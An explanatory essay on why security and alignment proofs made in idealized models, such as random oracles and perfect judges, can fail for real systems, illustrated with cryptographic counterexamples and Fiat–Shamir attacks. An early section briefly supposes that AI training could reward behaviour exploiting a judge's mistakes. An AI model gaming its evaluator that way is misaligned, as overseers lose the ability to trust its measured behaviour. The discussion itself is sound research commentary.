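# When safety results proved in idealized models fail to transfer to real systems

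## What a proof in an idealized model does and does not say

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system cannot do a certain kind of harm. Proofs require exact definitions, which real systems rarely have, so researchers usually prove their theorem in an idealized model, a simplified mathematical setting that no real system matches exactly. Cryptographers have worked this way since the 1980s. In some of their models, a scrambling function is perfectly random, or a computer reveals its answers but never how long it took to find them. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, have adopted the method and some of the cryptographers' tools. Some of their models include judges who never make mistakes and agents who are fully rational.

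Some of these results survive the return to real systems and others do not. The argument that people rely on when they make the return has the same shape in both fields:

1. A theorem shows that systems in model M are safe.
2. The real system S resembles M.
3. Therefore S is safe.

The proof supports only line 1. A theorem has the form "whatever satisfies assumptions A has property P". Reaching line 3 also requires showing that S satisfies A and that P is the kind of safety people wanted. If S satisfies A only approximately, the theorem does not apply unless someone has also proved that small departures from A weaken P only slightly.

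A proof about an idealized model shows what follows from the model's definitions, but only measurement can show whether a real system fits them. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a survey, Herley and van Oorschot say that philosophers settled this long ago and accuse security research of forgetting it. They quote the philosopher A. J. Ayer on what a geometry establishes: "if anything can be brought under the definitions, it will also satisfy the theorems." Claude Shannon expressed the same reservation about information theory, which he founded. He wrote that if a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact and needs testing in many situations.

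The standard name for the cryptographers' method, "provable security", makes it easy to mistake a proof about a model for a guarantee about a real system. Herley and van Oorschot object that one of the two words must be out of place, because a proof concerns a mathematical object, while the security people want depends on what happens in the world. They cite the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who once said that such proofs rule out all shortcuts for an attacker, "even ones we have not yet even imagined". His claim is true of attackers who stay inside the model.

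How much a false assumption matters depends on where the model is applied. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of the textbook law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum. Air hardly affects the law's prediction for a brick but ruins it for a feather. The assumption is equally false in both cases, so only testing shows where the law works. In security, a mismatch between model and system that would rarely matter by accident can matter every time, because an attacker looks for it. Training an AI system may have a similar effect without any attacker, if the training rewards behaviour that exploits a judge's mistakes.

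### Hash functions, interactive proofs, oracles and limits

A hash function is a short public program that turns a file of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string.

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls and the prover claims they differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. A prover who sees a difference answers correctly every time. If the balls look the same, the prover has to guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Completeness means that an honest prover can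 convince the verifier of every true claim. Soundness means that no cheating prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness here depends on the prover being unable to predict the coin tosses, since a prover who could would pass all twenty rounds with identical balls.

An oracle is a component that answers questions in one step. Everyone in the model has black-box access to it, which means they can ask it questions but cannot inspect its inner workings. Oracles simplify proofs, but they can also change which statements are true. In ordinary computation, every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently has an interactive proof. Adam Bouland and four colleagues have constructed an oracle that makes this false for computations with access to it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational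 Complexity. The two results do not conflict, because the proof of the ordinary theorem relies on examining the inner workings of the computation, which is impossible with an oracle.

Finally, many theorems hold only in the limit, meaning that they establish a result once n, the size of the input or key, is large enough, without saying how large. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) has an example from a classic proof about randomized algorithms. One step needs nᵏ·2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is a constant. For k = 10, this fails at every length from 2 to 58 and holds from 59 on. The gap is harmless in the proof because a mathematician can handle the short inputs separately, but an engineer whose inputs are all short gets no guarantee from that step.

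### Four ways the step can fail

Sometimes no real object can satisfy the assumption. A random oracle gives every new input an independent, uniformly random output, and no hash function can do that, because a short program fixes all its outputs in advance. Any instantiation, which replaces the idealized component with a concrete one, therefore makes the assumption false, and researchers still have to find out whether that makes the real system insecure.

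In other cases a real object could satisfy the assumption, but the one in use does not. Cryptographers had proved a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers, secure in a model that ignored differences in how a receiving computer reports errors. Real implementations reported errors differently depending on the cause. Attackers could extract a little information at a time by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching the responses. An engineer could build a receiver that responds to every error in the same way. When an alignment theorem treats a human judge as an oracle, there is a question of whether any human could meet that assumption, or merely whether the available judges do.

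A theorem can apply to the real system while its definition of safety leaves out a harm that matters. The handshake in WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, had a security proof from 2005. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), the proof established that the key the two devices agree on stays secret. In 2017, Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that exposes the traffic without revealing the key. It makes a device reinstall a key it is already using, which causes the device to repeat numbers that the encryption must use only once. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post, discusses how a formally proven protocol could have this flaw. Part of the explanation is that the handshake and the encryption protocol had separate proofs, and the problem arose in how the two interact.

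Finally, a guarantee can be too weak at realistic sizes. Proofs in cryptography typically show that anyone who broke the scheme could solve a famous hard problem with little extra work. But the extra work is only small in the limit, and at the key sizes in use it can be large enough to make the guarantee meaningless. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, whose criticism Herley and van Oorschot summarize, found recommended key sizes for which the theorem implies only that an attack takes a non-negative amount of time, or more than a tiny fraction of a second. A guarantee can also be too weak for large amounts of data. In BLOG@CACM's *We're Reaping Just What We Sowed*, the computer scientist Micah Beck criticizes textbooks for calling TCP, the protocol that carries most internet data, "reliable". Its 16-bit checksum catches most damaged data, but some undetected corruption becomes highly probable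 in a large enough transfer, so scientists who move very large files add longer checks of their own.

The remedy depends on the type of failure. Longer keys or a tighter proof can fix a weak bound, and better engineering can make a component meet an assumption that it used to violate. A harm that the definition omits requires a new definition and a new theorem. If no real object can satisfy the assumption, improving the component will not help. These categories can overlap, though. One critic quoted by Herley and van Oorschot described an SSH-like attack on TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, as a clever variant of the attack that the proof was supposed to exclude. On that reading, the definition was as much at fault as the software.

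### Mistakes, coding slips and conjectures

In all four cases the theorem is correct. A mistake in a proof is a different matter, because it removes line 1 of the argument. For example, a recent journal article purported to show that SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, requires close to exhaustive search. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) replied that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms and falls far short of a proof. The article's authors have answered, and Computational Complexity (2025) links to their reply without endorsing it. A coding error is also different, because the fault is a check that the design requires but a programmer left out. The theorem is right, the design may fit the model, and a patch fixes the problem.

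The hardest case to tell apart is a theorem that rests on a conjecture that turns out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Researchers have derived many other results from it. For example, if the hypothesis holds, no general method for finding k mutual acquaintances in a network of n people can do much better than checking every group of k.

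On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic soon released its own. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n·log log n/√(log n). Since log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and adds that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The conditional theorems still hold, and the problems they described may still be hard, but the theorems no longer give a reason to believe that they are.

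This resembles a failed idealization in that a valid proof rests on a false premise, but until someone refuted the hypothesis, it might have been true. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, though he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. Gasarch gave his reasons for believing this one in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), written around 2024. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, and in his opinion there was none. He wished for stronger reasons. By November, two more of his favourite hardness assumptions had also been refuted, while a fourth conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true, and he counted himself right on one of the four.

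Decades of failed attacks on a conjecture are some evidence that it is true, and therefore evidence for whatever follows from it. An idealization such as the random oracle can't gain support this way, because we already know that it is false of every program. We can only ask whether its falsehood matters for the system at hand, and the theorem doesn't help us answer that.

The refutation is also an extreme case of a result in the limit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's parameters that the algorithm attaining its main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything else.

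Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, uses "theory-practice gap" for the difference in capability between the best system that known alignment methods could yield in principle and the one developers will actually manage to build with them, given practical problems such as the difficulty of collecting good human feedback. This is a different problem from a proof failing to transfer, because the gap can exist where nobody has proved a theorem, and closing it would not make a theorem apply where its assumptions are false.

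### Why researchers prove such theorems anyway

The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk has argued that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a scheme are infeasible, so a formal model is the only way to reason about whether they are. Herley and van Oorschot agree that measurement and simulation can't show this, but they argue that formal reasoning can't either, at least for the system people use. The value of a proof therefore depends on how well the proved property translates to that system.

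That answer seems right, but much of the defence still holds. A test covers the attacks that the testers thought of, while a theorem excludes every attack that fits the model, including ones nobody has thought of. Herley and van Oorschot grant that proofs rule out important classes of attack in this way. An attacker then has to break one of the theorem's assumptions, which a carefully stated theorem lists. Jean Paul Degabriele and colleagues, two of whom had found the SSH attack, could say exactly what the earlier proof had omitted. They also remark that no science offers an absolute guarantee of its results. Exact claims are similarly useful in physics, where astronomers found Neptune because the orbit of Uranus differed slightly from what the theory predicted.

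In alignment, the defence of idealized proofs depends more on the scarcity of relevant tests. Developers may need assurance about systems more capable than any they have tried, in situations unlike those in training, and about successors that those systems help to build. Results from experiments on present models can only be extrapolated to such cases, whereas a theorem covers any system that meets its assumptions, however capable. Defenders do not expect their first assumptions to be right, so they propose to start with simple theorems, check the consequences by experiment, and build only on what holds up. Even a proof with a premise known to be false may be informative, since a proof that a program accepts correction in a world of Newtonian physics could be good evidence about how the same program would behave in a quantum world.

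Sceptics reply that the assumptions are the hard part. Nobody has a convincing formal description of a human overseer, biases included. Smaller departures can also invalidate a guarantee, since a proof about training may assume infinitely small steps, while real training takes finite steps that can lead to a different outcome. Much of the disagreement depends on how many chances developers will get to correct failures. If they can release a system, see what goes wrong and repair it easily, they will probably learn more from experience than from a theorem with doubtful premises. But if the first serious failure could be irreversible, they will have to extrapolate with or without a theorem, and a theorem at least gives them a written list of assumptions to check beforehand.

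## Random oracles and the schemes no real hash function can secure

In 1998, three cryptographers proved that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Many cryptographers had hoped that, although no hash function can be a random oracle, a good enough one could always replace it safely.

### The random oracle model

Designers had been treating hash functions as if they were random for years before Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned the habit into an explicit method. In their model everyone, attackers included, can query one random oracle, whose answers can be as long as the protocol needs. No computer could store such an object. For inputs of 256 bits alone its table would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, so the model simply supposes that somebody holds the table and answers queries at no cost. The method has four steps:

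1. Define the task, such as signing documents, in a world where all parties share a random oracle.
2. Design an efficient protocol for that world.
3. Prove that the protocol meets the definition.
4. Replace every query to the oracle with the computation of a real hash function h.

Bellare and Rogaway described the last step, replacing the random oracle with a real hash function, as heuristic. Their proofs covered only the model, and they trusted the replacement because protocols designed this way had held up so far.

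The main attraction was speed. One provably secure encryption scheme of the time applied a trapdoor function f separately for each bit of a message. Anyone can compute f, but only the holder of a secret key can undo it. If f's output is k bits long, the encrypted message is about k times as long as the original. A later scheme kept messages short but still needed slow arithmetic for every bit. Bellare and Rogaway's scheme picks one random string r, sends f(r), and hides the message by combining it bit by bit with G(r), the oracle's output for r. An eavesdropper who cannot undo f does not know r, and G(r) is random to anyone who has not queried the oracle on r. With k = 2,048, a 1,000-bit message grows to about 3,000 bits under this scheme and to about two million under the first scheme.

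The model also helped justify things engineers were already doing. They commonly signed a message by hashing it and then applying the secret inverse of f to the result. The usual requirement on hash functions, that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, is not enough to make this method secure. Bellare and Rogaway proved that the method is secure if a random oracle replaces the hash function.

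They also warned that it is easy to construct unnatural protocols that mention h and fail when h replaces the oracle. They therefore required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function, but they did not define "independent".

### Correlation intractability

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, asked what properties a hash function would need to replace the oracle safely in any protocol. No single fixed function f can do this. Consider a protocol in which an honest party, on receiving a message m, queries the oracle on m and reveals a secret if the answer equals f(m). A random oracle almost never gives that answer, so the protocol is secure in the model. But if f replaces the oracle, the party reveals its secret every time. Bellare and Rogaway had this sort of protocol in mind, because its designer needs to know f beforehand.

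To rule out protocols that have the hash function written into them, Canetti and colleagues considered families of functions. A family is one program that takes a seed s and an input x and returns fₛ(x). The designers finish the protocol before s is drawn at random and published, so they cannot know which function will be used.

A good family should at least make it hard to find an input that stands in some rare relation to its own output. A relation R is a set of pairs (x, y). It is *evasive* if no efficient algorithm that queries a random oracle O can find an x with (x, O(x)) in R, except with negligible probability. For example, the pairs in which y is all zeros form an evasive relation, but the pairs in which y starts with a zero do not, since about half of all inputs qualify. A family is *correlation intractable* if, for every evasive relation R, no efficient algorithm can find an x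 with (x, fₛ(x)) in R, except with negligible probability, even though the random seed s is public.

No family has this property. Given any family, let R consist of the pairs (s, fₛ(s)), in which the function with seed s receives its own seed as input. Each x belongs to at most one pair (x, y) in R, so an oracle with 256-bit answers returns a matching y with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. An attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁹⁶, or one in 10⁵⁹, so R is evasive. Against the real family, an attacker succeeds in one attempt by reading the public seed s and outputting it, because (s, fₛ(s)) is in R by definition.

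### The signature scheme

A digital signature scheme gives a signer a secret key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Cryptographers call the scheme secure if an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

Canetti and colleagues start from a secure scheme and add an instruction. Before signing a message m, the signer checks whether (m, O(m)) is in a certain evasive relation. If it is, the signer outputs the secret key. Otherwise, it signs as usual. They also change the checking procedure to accept anything as a signature on such a message. These additions are harmless in the model because an attacker who triggered them would have found a pair in an evasive relation. In the proof, they choose the relation in three stages.

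The simplest choice is the relation from the previous proof, for one particular family of hash functions. The resulting scheme is secure in the random oracle model but broken with that family, since the attacker can ask for a signature on the seed. A different family might still make it secure.

The second stage covers all families with a single relation. Programs are strings, so they can be numbered. The signer reads the message m as a pair (i, s), runs program number i with seed s on m itself, and compares the output with O(m). If they are equal, it reveals the key. With a random oracle, the earlier calculation still applies. The program selected by a message has one output on that message, and the oracle matches it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so 2⁶⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁹⁶.

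Suppose someone replaces the oracle with a real hash function. That function is a program, so it has a number i, and its seed s is public. The attacker asks for a signature on the message (i, s), which encodes the hash function's own code and seed. The signer runs program i with seed s on this message and also computes the "oracle's answer" for it. Both results now come from the same program with the same seed and input, so they match and the signer reveals the key.

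The remaining difficulty is that the signer has to run whatever program it receives, and no fixed power of the input length n works as a time limit. A program counts as "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, but the power differs from program to program. A signer that gives up after n¹⁰ steps could be secure with a hash function that needs n¹¹. Canetti and colleagues therefore set the limit at n^(log n), which eventually exceeds every fixed power. But this limit would make an honest signer too slow, because it allows 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a 1,024-bit input.

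The third stage uses CS proofs ("computationally sound" proofs), which the cryptographer Silvio Micali invented, to shift this work to the attacker. A CS proof is a short certificate that a program accepts an input within t steps. The time to check it grows only with a power of log t, which is 100 when t is 2¹⁰⁰. The time to produce it depends on how long the program actually runs, even if t is much larger. In the final scheme, a message consists of i, s and a certificate, and the signer checks the certificate instead of running the program. An attacker who faces a real hash function can produce the certificate quickly, because a usable hash function runs quickly.

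The scheme remains insecure even if CS proofs, which also need a random oracle, lose their soundness when a hash function replaces it. Soundness matters only in the random oracle model, where it stops an attacker from certifying a false match. With a hash function the match is real, so the attacker needs only completeness, which CS proofs have whatever function is used as the oracle.

The final scheme runs at ordinary speed and is secure with a random oracle, but it reveals its key when any hash function replaces the oracle. Its definition doesn't refer to any particular hash function, so it fails even with ones that nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to dismiss under Bellare and Rogaway's requirement that a scheme be independent of the hash function. The same addition can be made to an encryption scheme, where a specially made ciphertext causes the decryption procedure to output its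 key. According to Canetti and colleagues, it can also be made to practically any other application.

### What a short description gives an attacker

The attack works only because a real function has a short description, which an attacker can feed back into the scheme, and a random oracle has none. *Indifferentiability, Impossibility Results on Reductions, and Applications to the Random Oracle Methodology* (Maurer, Renner and Holenstein, 2003) gives a simpler version of the construction, in which a counting argument establishes this difference. The signer receives a program P of n bits and compares its outputs with the oracle's on the inputs 1 to 2n + 128. If all the outputs agree, the signer reveals the key. The message also contains a row of t marks, which allows P to run for t steps, so a slower program needs a longer message and the signer's running time stays in proportion.

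SHA-256, a widely used hash function, can be written in fewer than 8,192 bits of JavaScript. For a program of 8,192 bits, the signer would compare 16,512 outputs and find no difference if the oracle were SHA-256. A random oracle's answers to the same questions contain at least 16,512 random bits. Only 2⁸¹⁹² programs of that length exist, so the chance that any of them reproduces the answers is at most 2⁸¹⁹² × 2⁻¹⁶⁵¹² = 2⁻⁸³²⁰. Summing these bounds over all program lengths gives about 2⁻¹²⁸. Even an attacker with unlimited time and queries would almost certainly fail, because there would be no winning program to find.

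Canetti and colleagues found that allowing only inputs too short to hold the description does little to block the attack. Correlation intractability remains impossible if the seed is noticeably shorter than one input and one output together. It is also impossible with a longer seed if the attacker can use many inputs, because the attacker can then spell out the seed s one bit at a time, with the pair (i, i-th bit of s) as the i-th input. For a seed of k bits and outputs of at least two bits, a random oracle agrees with a given seed's function on all k inputs with probability at most 2⁻²ᵏ. There are 2ᵏ seeds, so the chance of agreement with any of them is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which makes the relation evasive, but the real function always satisfies it.

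Their negative results leave some narrower possibilities. Kobbi Nissim showed that if the designers fix one efficiently checkable relation in advance, a hash family with long enough seeds can resist it. Cryptographers have since proved certain hash functions adequate for particular protocols. Others have changed the idealized model. *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation* describes an ideal hash function that comes with a key, so that a cryptosystem can use the function's code. The random oracle model cannot represent such systems.

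### Three authors, three conclusions

Canetti and colleagues disagreed about what their theorem meant for practice and printed three separate conclusions.

Ran Canetti drew the harshest conclusion, that the random oracle model is a bad abstraction for analysing security. He accepted that every proof leaves something out. Cryptographers routinely treat a networked computer as a simple machine that runs one algorithm, but they believe that a protocol proved secure in that model has *some* secure implementation. A protocol proved secure in the random oracle model may have none. He added that such proofs lose one of the great benefits of modern cryptography, the link between breaking a scheme and solving a famous hard problem. If the proof uses a random oracle, someone could break every implementation of the scheme without solving the problem, so the long history of failed attempts to solve it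 is no evidence that an implementation is secure.

Oded Goldreich thought the lesson should have been clear without the theorem, because nobody had ever justified the step from the model to an implementation, and scientists should not draw unjustified conclusions. He would allow the model as a sanity check. Designers should drop a scheme that fails it, but should infer nothing from a pass alone. He advised leaving random oracle proofs out of published papers for the time being, because he thought the harm from misreading them outweighed the benefit of reporting a passed check.

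Shai Halevi was uneasy for a different reason. He thought a good theory should explain why schemes designed this way kept resisting attack, and theirs did not. He considered three explanations and rejected the first, pure luck. The second was that attacks existed but were hard to find, which would become less likely with each year that passed without one. The third was that the published schemes shared some unidentified feature that made it valid to replace the random oracle with a real hash function. The feature would have to be subtle, since a small change can turn almost any scheme into one with no secure implementation. In practice he would "much rather" see standards built on schemes with a random oracle proof than on schemes without one, because the proof rules out every attack that treats the hash function as a black box, and these are often the easiest attacks to find.

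### Whether the counterexamples are contrived

No sensible engineer would build a signer that runs programs found in its messages and reveals its key if one of them matches its hash function. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw. In *The random oracle model*, a retrospective on the method's first two decades, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argue that there is no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness in the protocol. They also describe cases in which designers trying to avoid random oracles introduced weaknesses that the original protocols did not have.

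Experience from those decades largely supports them. When schemes with random oracle proofs failed in use, the cause was normally a weak hash function such as MD5, and a better function fixed the problem. But that experience comes only from the schemes that people happened to build. "Contrived" has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove that only contrived schemes fail. The oddest part of the counterexample is a component that processes programs supplied by strangers. Newer systems that prove statements about the execution of arbitrary programs do this routinely, and researchers published attacks on proof systems of this sort in 2025 and 2026.

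Even before then, the counterexamples had moved closer to real designs. In a typical three-message proof, the prover sends a commitment, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds to it. The Fiat–Shamir transform computes the challenge by hashing the commitment, so the prover can write out the whole proof alone. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed a three-message protocol for which the transform is insecure with every hash function, as Ananth, Bhaskar and colleagues recount in *On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* (2013). They started from a technique of Boaz Barak's, which yields protocols that are sound while the prover can only exchange messages with the verifier, but unsound once the prover has the verifier's code. The transform replaces the verifier with a hash function whose code is public, so the resulting proof is unsound.

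Marc Fischlin's 2005 alternative avoids the 2003 counterexample, but Ananth and colleagues found another that defeats it. Fischlin's prover runs several copies of the protocol. In each copy it tries one challenge after another until a hash of all the commitments, the challenge and the response ends in a set number of zeros. The 2003 counterexample does not carry over because the hash function is used only to check the result. Ananth and colleagues took a normal protocol and added a second way to pass it, in which the prover includes a program in the commitment and the verifier uses that program to calculate the one challenge on which it will accept. A live verifier chooses its challenge at random, so a cheating prover would have to be lucky. After Fischlin's transform, the cheating prover can submit the hash function itself as the program, and the one acceptable challenge is then the one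 that gives the required zeros. The result applies to every hash function whose running time stays below a limit fixed in advance, which can be set high enough to include the standard ones. It leaves open whether a slower function, chosen to suit the protocol, would be secure.

In *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach extended the list to several prominent ways of converting one encryption scheme into another. One of them, Encrypt-with-Hash, removes the randomness from encryption by computing the scheme's random choices from a hash. Their results assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. This was a bold assumption at the time, but cryptographers have since shown how to construct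 such obfuscation by assuming that four better-understood problems are hard.

Designers created all of these conversions for actual use, so the counterexamples are harder to dismiss as contrived. But in the Fiat–Shamir and Fischlin examples, researchers still built the input protocol to make the transform fail. Up to 2024, then, critics could show that widely used methods were unsafe *in general*, while defenders could reply that nobody had broken them on the inputs people actually used.

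### A true theorem that fails with a random oracle

In all these examples the oracle makes a scheme look safer than it is. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a famous case of the opposite error, in which random oracles make a powerful kind of proof look impossible.

IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover of unlimited power can prove, through interaction, to a verifier with limited time. The verifier must accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and, whatever the prover does, accept false ones with probability below 1/3. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. A verifier with limited time can therefore check the results of computations that it could never carry out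 itself.

Charles Bennett and John Gill had earlier proposed, as the Random Oracle Hypothesis, that any relationship between such classes that holds for almost all oracles also holds for ordinary computers, which have no oracle. The idea was plausible because a random oracle has no structure that could favour one class over another, and because most known results agreed with what researchers already believed. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) refuted it in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* by proving that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. Others had already found less natural counterexamples.

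The proof uses an oracle that answers yes or no to each string. The problem is to decide whether the number of n-bit strings with the answer "yes" is odd. A computer with little memory can do this by going through all the strings and keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. A verifier has time for only a few queries. If n is 100 and the verifier can make a million queries, the average string has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of being among them. Suppose that the number is odd and that the verifier accepts this claim, as it should, with probability above 2/3. If the oracle's answer is then changed on one string that the verifier is unlikely to query, the number becomes even and the claim false, but a cheating prover can behave as before. The verifier can detect the change only by querying that string, so it still accepts with probability above 1/3, which the definition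 does not allow. Chang and colleagues show that for large n any given verifier fails in this way on more than a third of all oracles. It can fail again at each longer input length, so the probability that it never fails is zero.

Shamir's theorem still holds because the verifier can use the description of an ordinary computation to convert a claim about it into claims about low-degree polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the prover lies about one, a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the lie. This kind of check doesn't work for a random oracle, because changing one answer leaves all the others unchanged. The 2026 paper *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* draws on Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson's result that the proof works again if the oracle's answers come in the form of a low-degree polynomial, which confirms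 this explanation. Access to a description therefore makes the interactive proof possible, although it also destroys the security of the signature scheme.

Oracle results misled researchers about interactive proofs for some time. The class coNP includes the problem of showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Many believed that such problems had no interactive proofs in general, because Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle for which they do not. Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan then proved that they do have interactive proofs when there is no oracle. Istrate (2026), in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity*, proves that with a random oracle, coNP almost certainly contains a problem whose "yes" instances do not have even one infinite subset in IP, the class of problems with interactive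 proofs.

Random oracles sometimes give the right answer. Chang and colleagues define a class called IPP, which differs from IP only in its thresholds. The verifier must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, and the gap between the two may be tiny. IPP equals PSPACE both without an oracle and relative to every oracle, so a small change in the definition can determine whether a random oracle is a reliable guide. Chang and colleagues asked whether there are identifiable kinds of problem for which random oracles give the right answer, and Halevi later asked much the same question about cryptographic schemes.

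## How a proof system in use was shown to accept false statements

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) broke a proof system that was designed for ordinary use and that a company was already offering to customers. Their attack exploits the Fiat–Shamir transform, the usual way of turning an interactive proof into a document that anyone can check later. It works whichever hash function the system uses, even if that function has no weakness. Until then, defenders of random oracle proofs could still say that only specially built protocols failed with every real hash function.

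### Replacing the questioner with a hash function

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the transform using the example of a professor who has time to grade only 10 of a student's 100 homework answers. The student locks each answer in its own box, the professor draws ten numbers from a hat, and the student opens those ten boxes. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten opened boxes contain right answers is about 1 in 1,700. The check works because the student locks the boxes before anyone knows the numbers.

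An audience has less reason to be convinced, because the student might have bribed the professor to put only certain numbers in the hat. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have this problem. They are too slow to do most of their own computing, so untrusted outside computers do it, and thousands of other machines must then verify the result.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the hat with a hash function. They wanted a way to make digital signatures, but the method works for any interactive proof in which the verifier only sends random challenges:

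1. The prover writes its first message, which includes a commitment to its secret data. A commitment is a short string, like a label on a locked box, that stops the prover from changing the data later.
2. The prover hashes this message together with the statement it wants to prove, and uses the result as the challenge.
3. It responds as it would to a live verifier.
4. If the protocol has more rounds, it hashes everything so far to get each new challenge.
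5. It publishes all the messages, so that anyone can recompute the hashes and check the responses.

A cheating prover can calculate the challenge in advance, but if it changes its commitment to suit, the hash changes and so does the challenge. It can only keep trying new commitments until it gets a challenge it can answer. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses this tactic, known as grinding, in the Cryptography Engineering post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*. Grinding is hopeless against a random oracle if the prover can answer only one challenge in 2²⁵⁶.

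David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure in the random oracle model. The oracle gives every new commitment a fresh random challenge, so each attempt to cheat is no more likely to succeed than one attempt against a live verifier. Their proof covered protocols with a fixed number of rounds. Cryptographers later extended it to longer protocols that meet a stricter condition, roughly that a prover who is on course to be rejected after any round will almost certainly still be on course to be rejected after the next.

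### Protocols built to fail

Goldwasser and Kalai's 2003 counterexample showed that this theorem does not carry over to real hash functions in general. The idea behind it goes back to Barak (2001), and *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) simplifies it to a toy protocol. The prover claims that a program C outputs y on some secret input. It commits to the input, receives a random challenge, and then reveals both C and the input. The verifier accepts if C outputs y on that input. It also accepts if C outputs a zero followed by the challenge, even though this has no bearing on the claim.

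The extra rule is harmless with a live verifier, because the prover must choose C and its input before the verifier picks the challenge. After the transform, the prover can write a program that computes the challenge and outputs it with a zero in front, then claim that the output is all ones. The claim is false for every input, but the verifier always accepts it.

Ran Canetti, one of the three cryptographers behind the 1998 result on random oracles, told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way". In 2019 James Bartusek and four colleagues came closer to practice by attacking a standard method of building proofs from hash functions, but their attack still required one of the method's components to be contrived. The 2025 attack required no contrived component, because the protocol it targets already had a loophole much like the absurd rule.

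### The GKR protocol

The attack grew out of the Ethereum Foundation's plan to reward anyone who could break a Fiat–Shamir proof that used Poseidon, a popular hash function. In October 2024 the foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the bounty announcement. He thought the wording was too loose, because cryptographers already knew of contrived protocols that fail with any hash function, and he was startled to learn that the foundation's own cryptographers had not heard of them. He began working with two of those cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, and Soukhanov suggested attacking systems built on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

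GKR proves what a program outputs. The program has to be an arithmetic circuit, which consists of layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field. In a field of 97 elements, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 96 + 1 = 0. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. In the version that companies use, the prover claims to know a secret input w, called the witness, for which a circuit C outputs y. With a live verifier, the protocol goes as follows:

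1. The verifier stores a digest of C, usually a short hash of the circuit's description.
2. The prover sends y and a commitment to w.
3. The verifier picks a random point r and works out what y implies at that point.
4. The two sides go back through the circuit one layer at a time, replacing a claim about each layer with a claim about the layer that feeds it.
5. When only a claim about the witness remains, the verifier checks it against the commitment.

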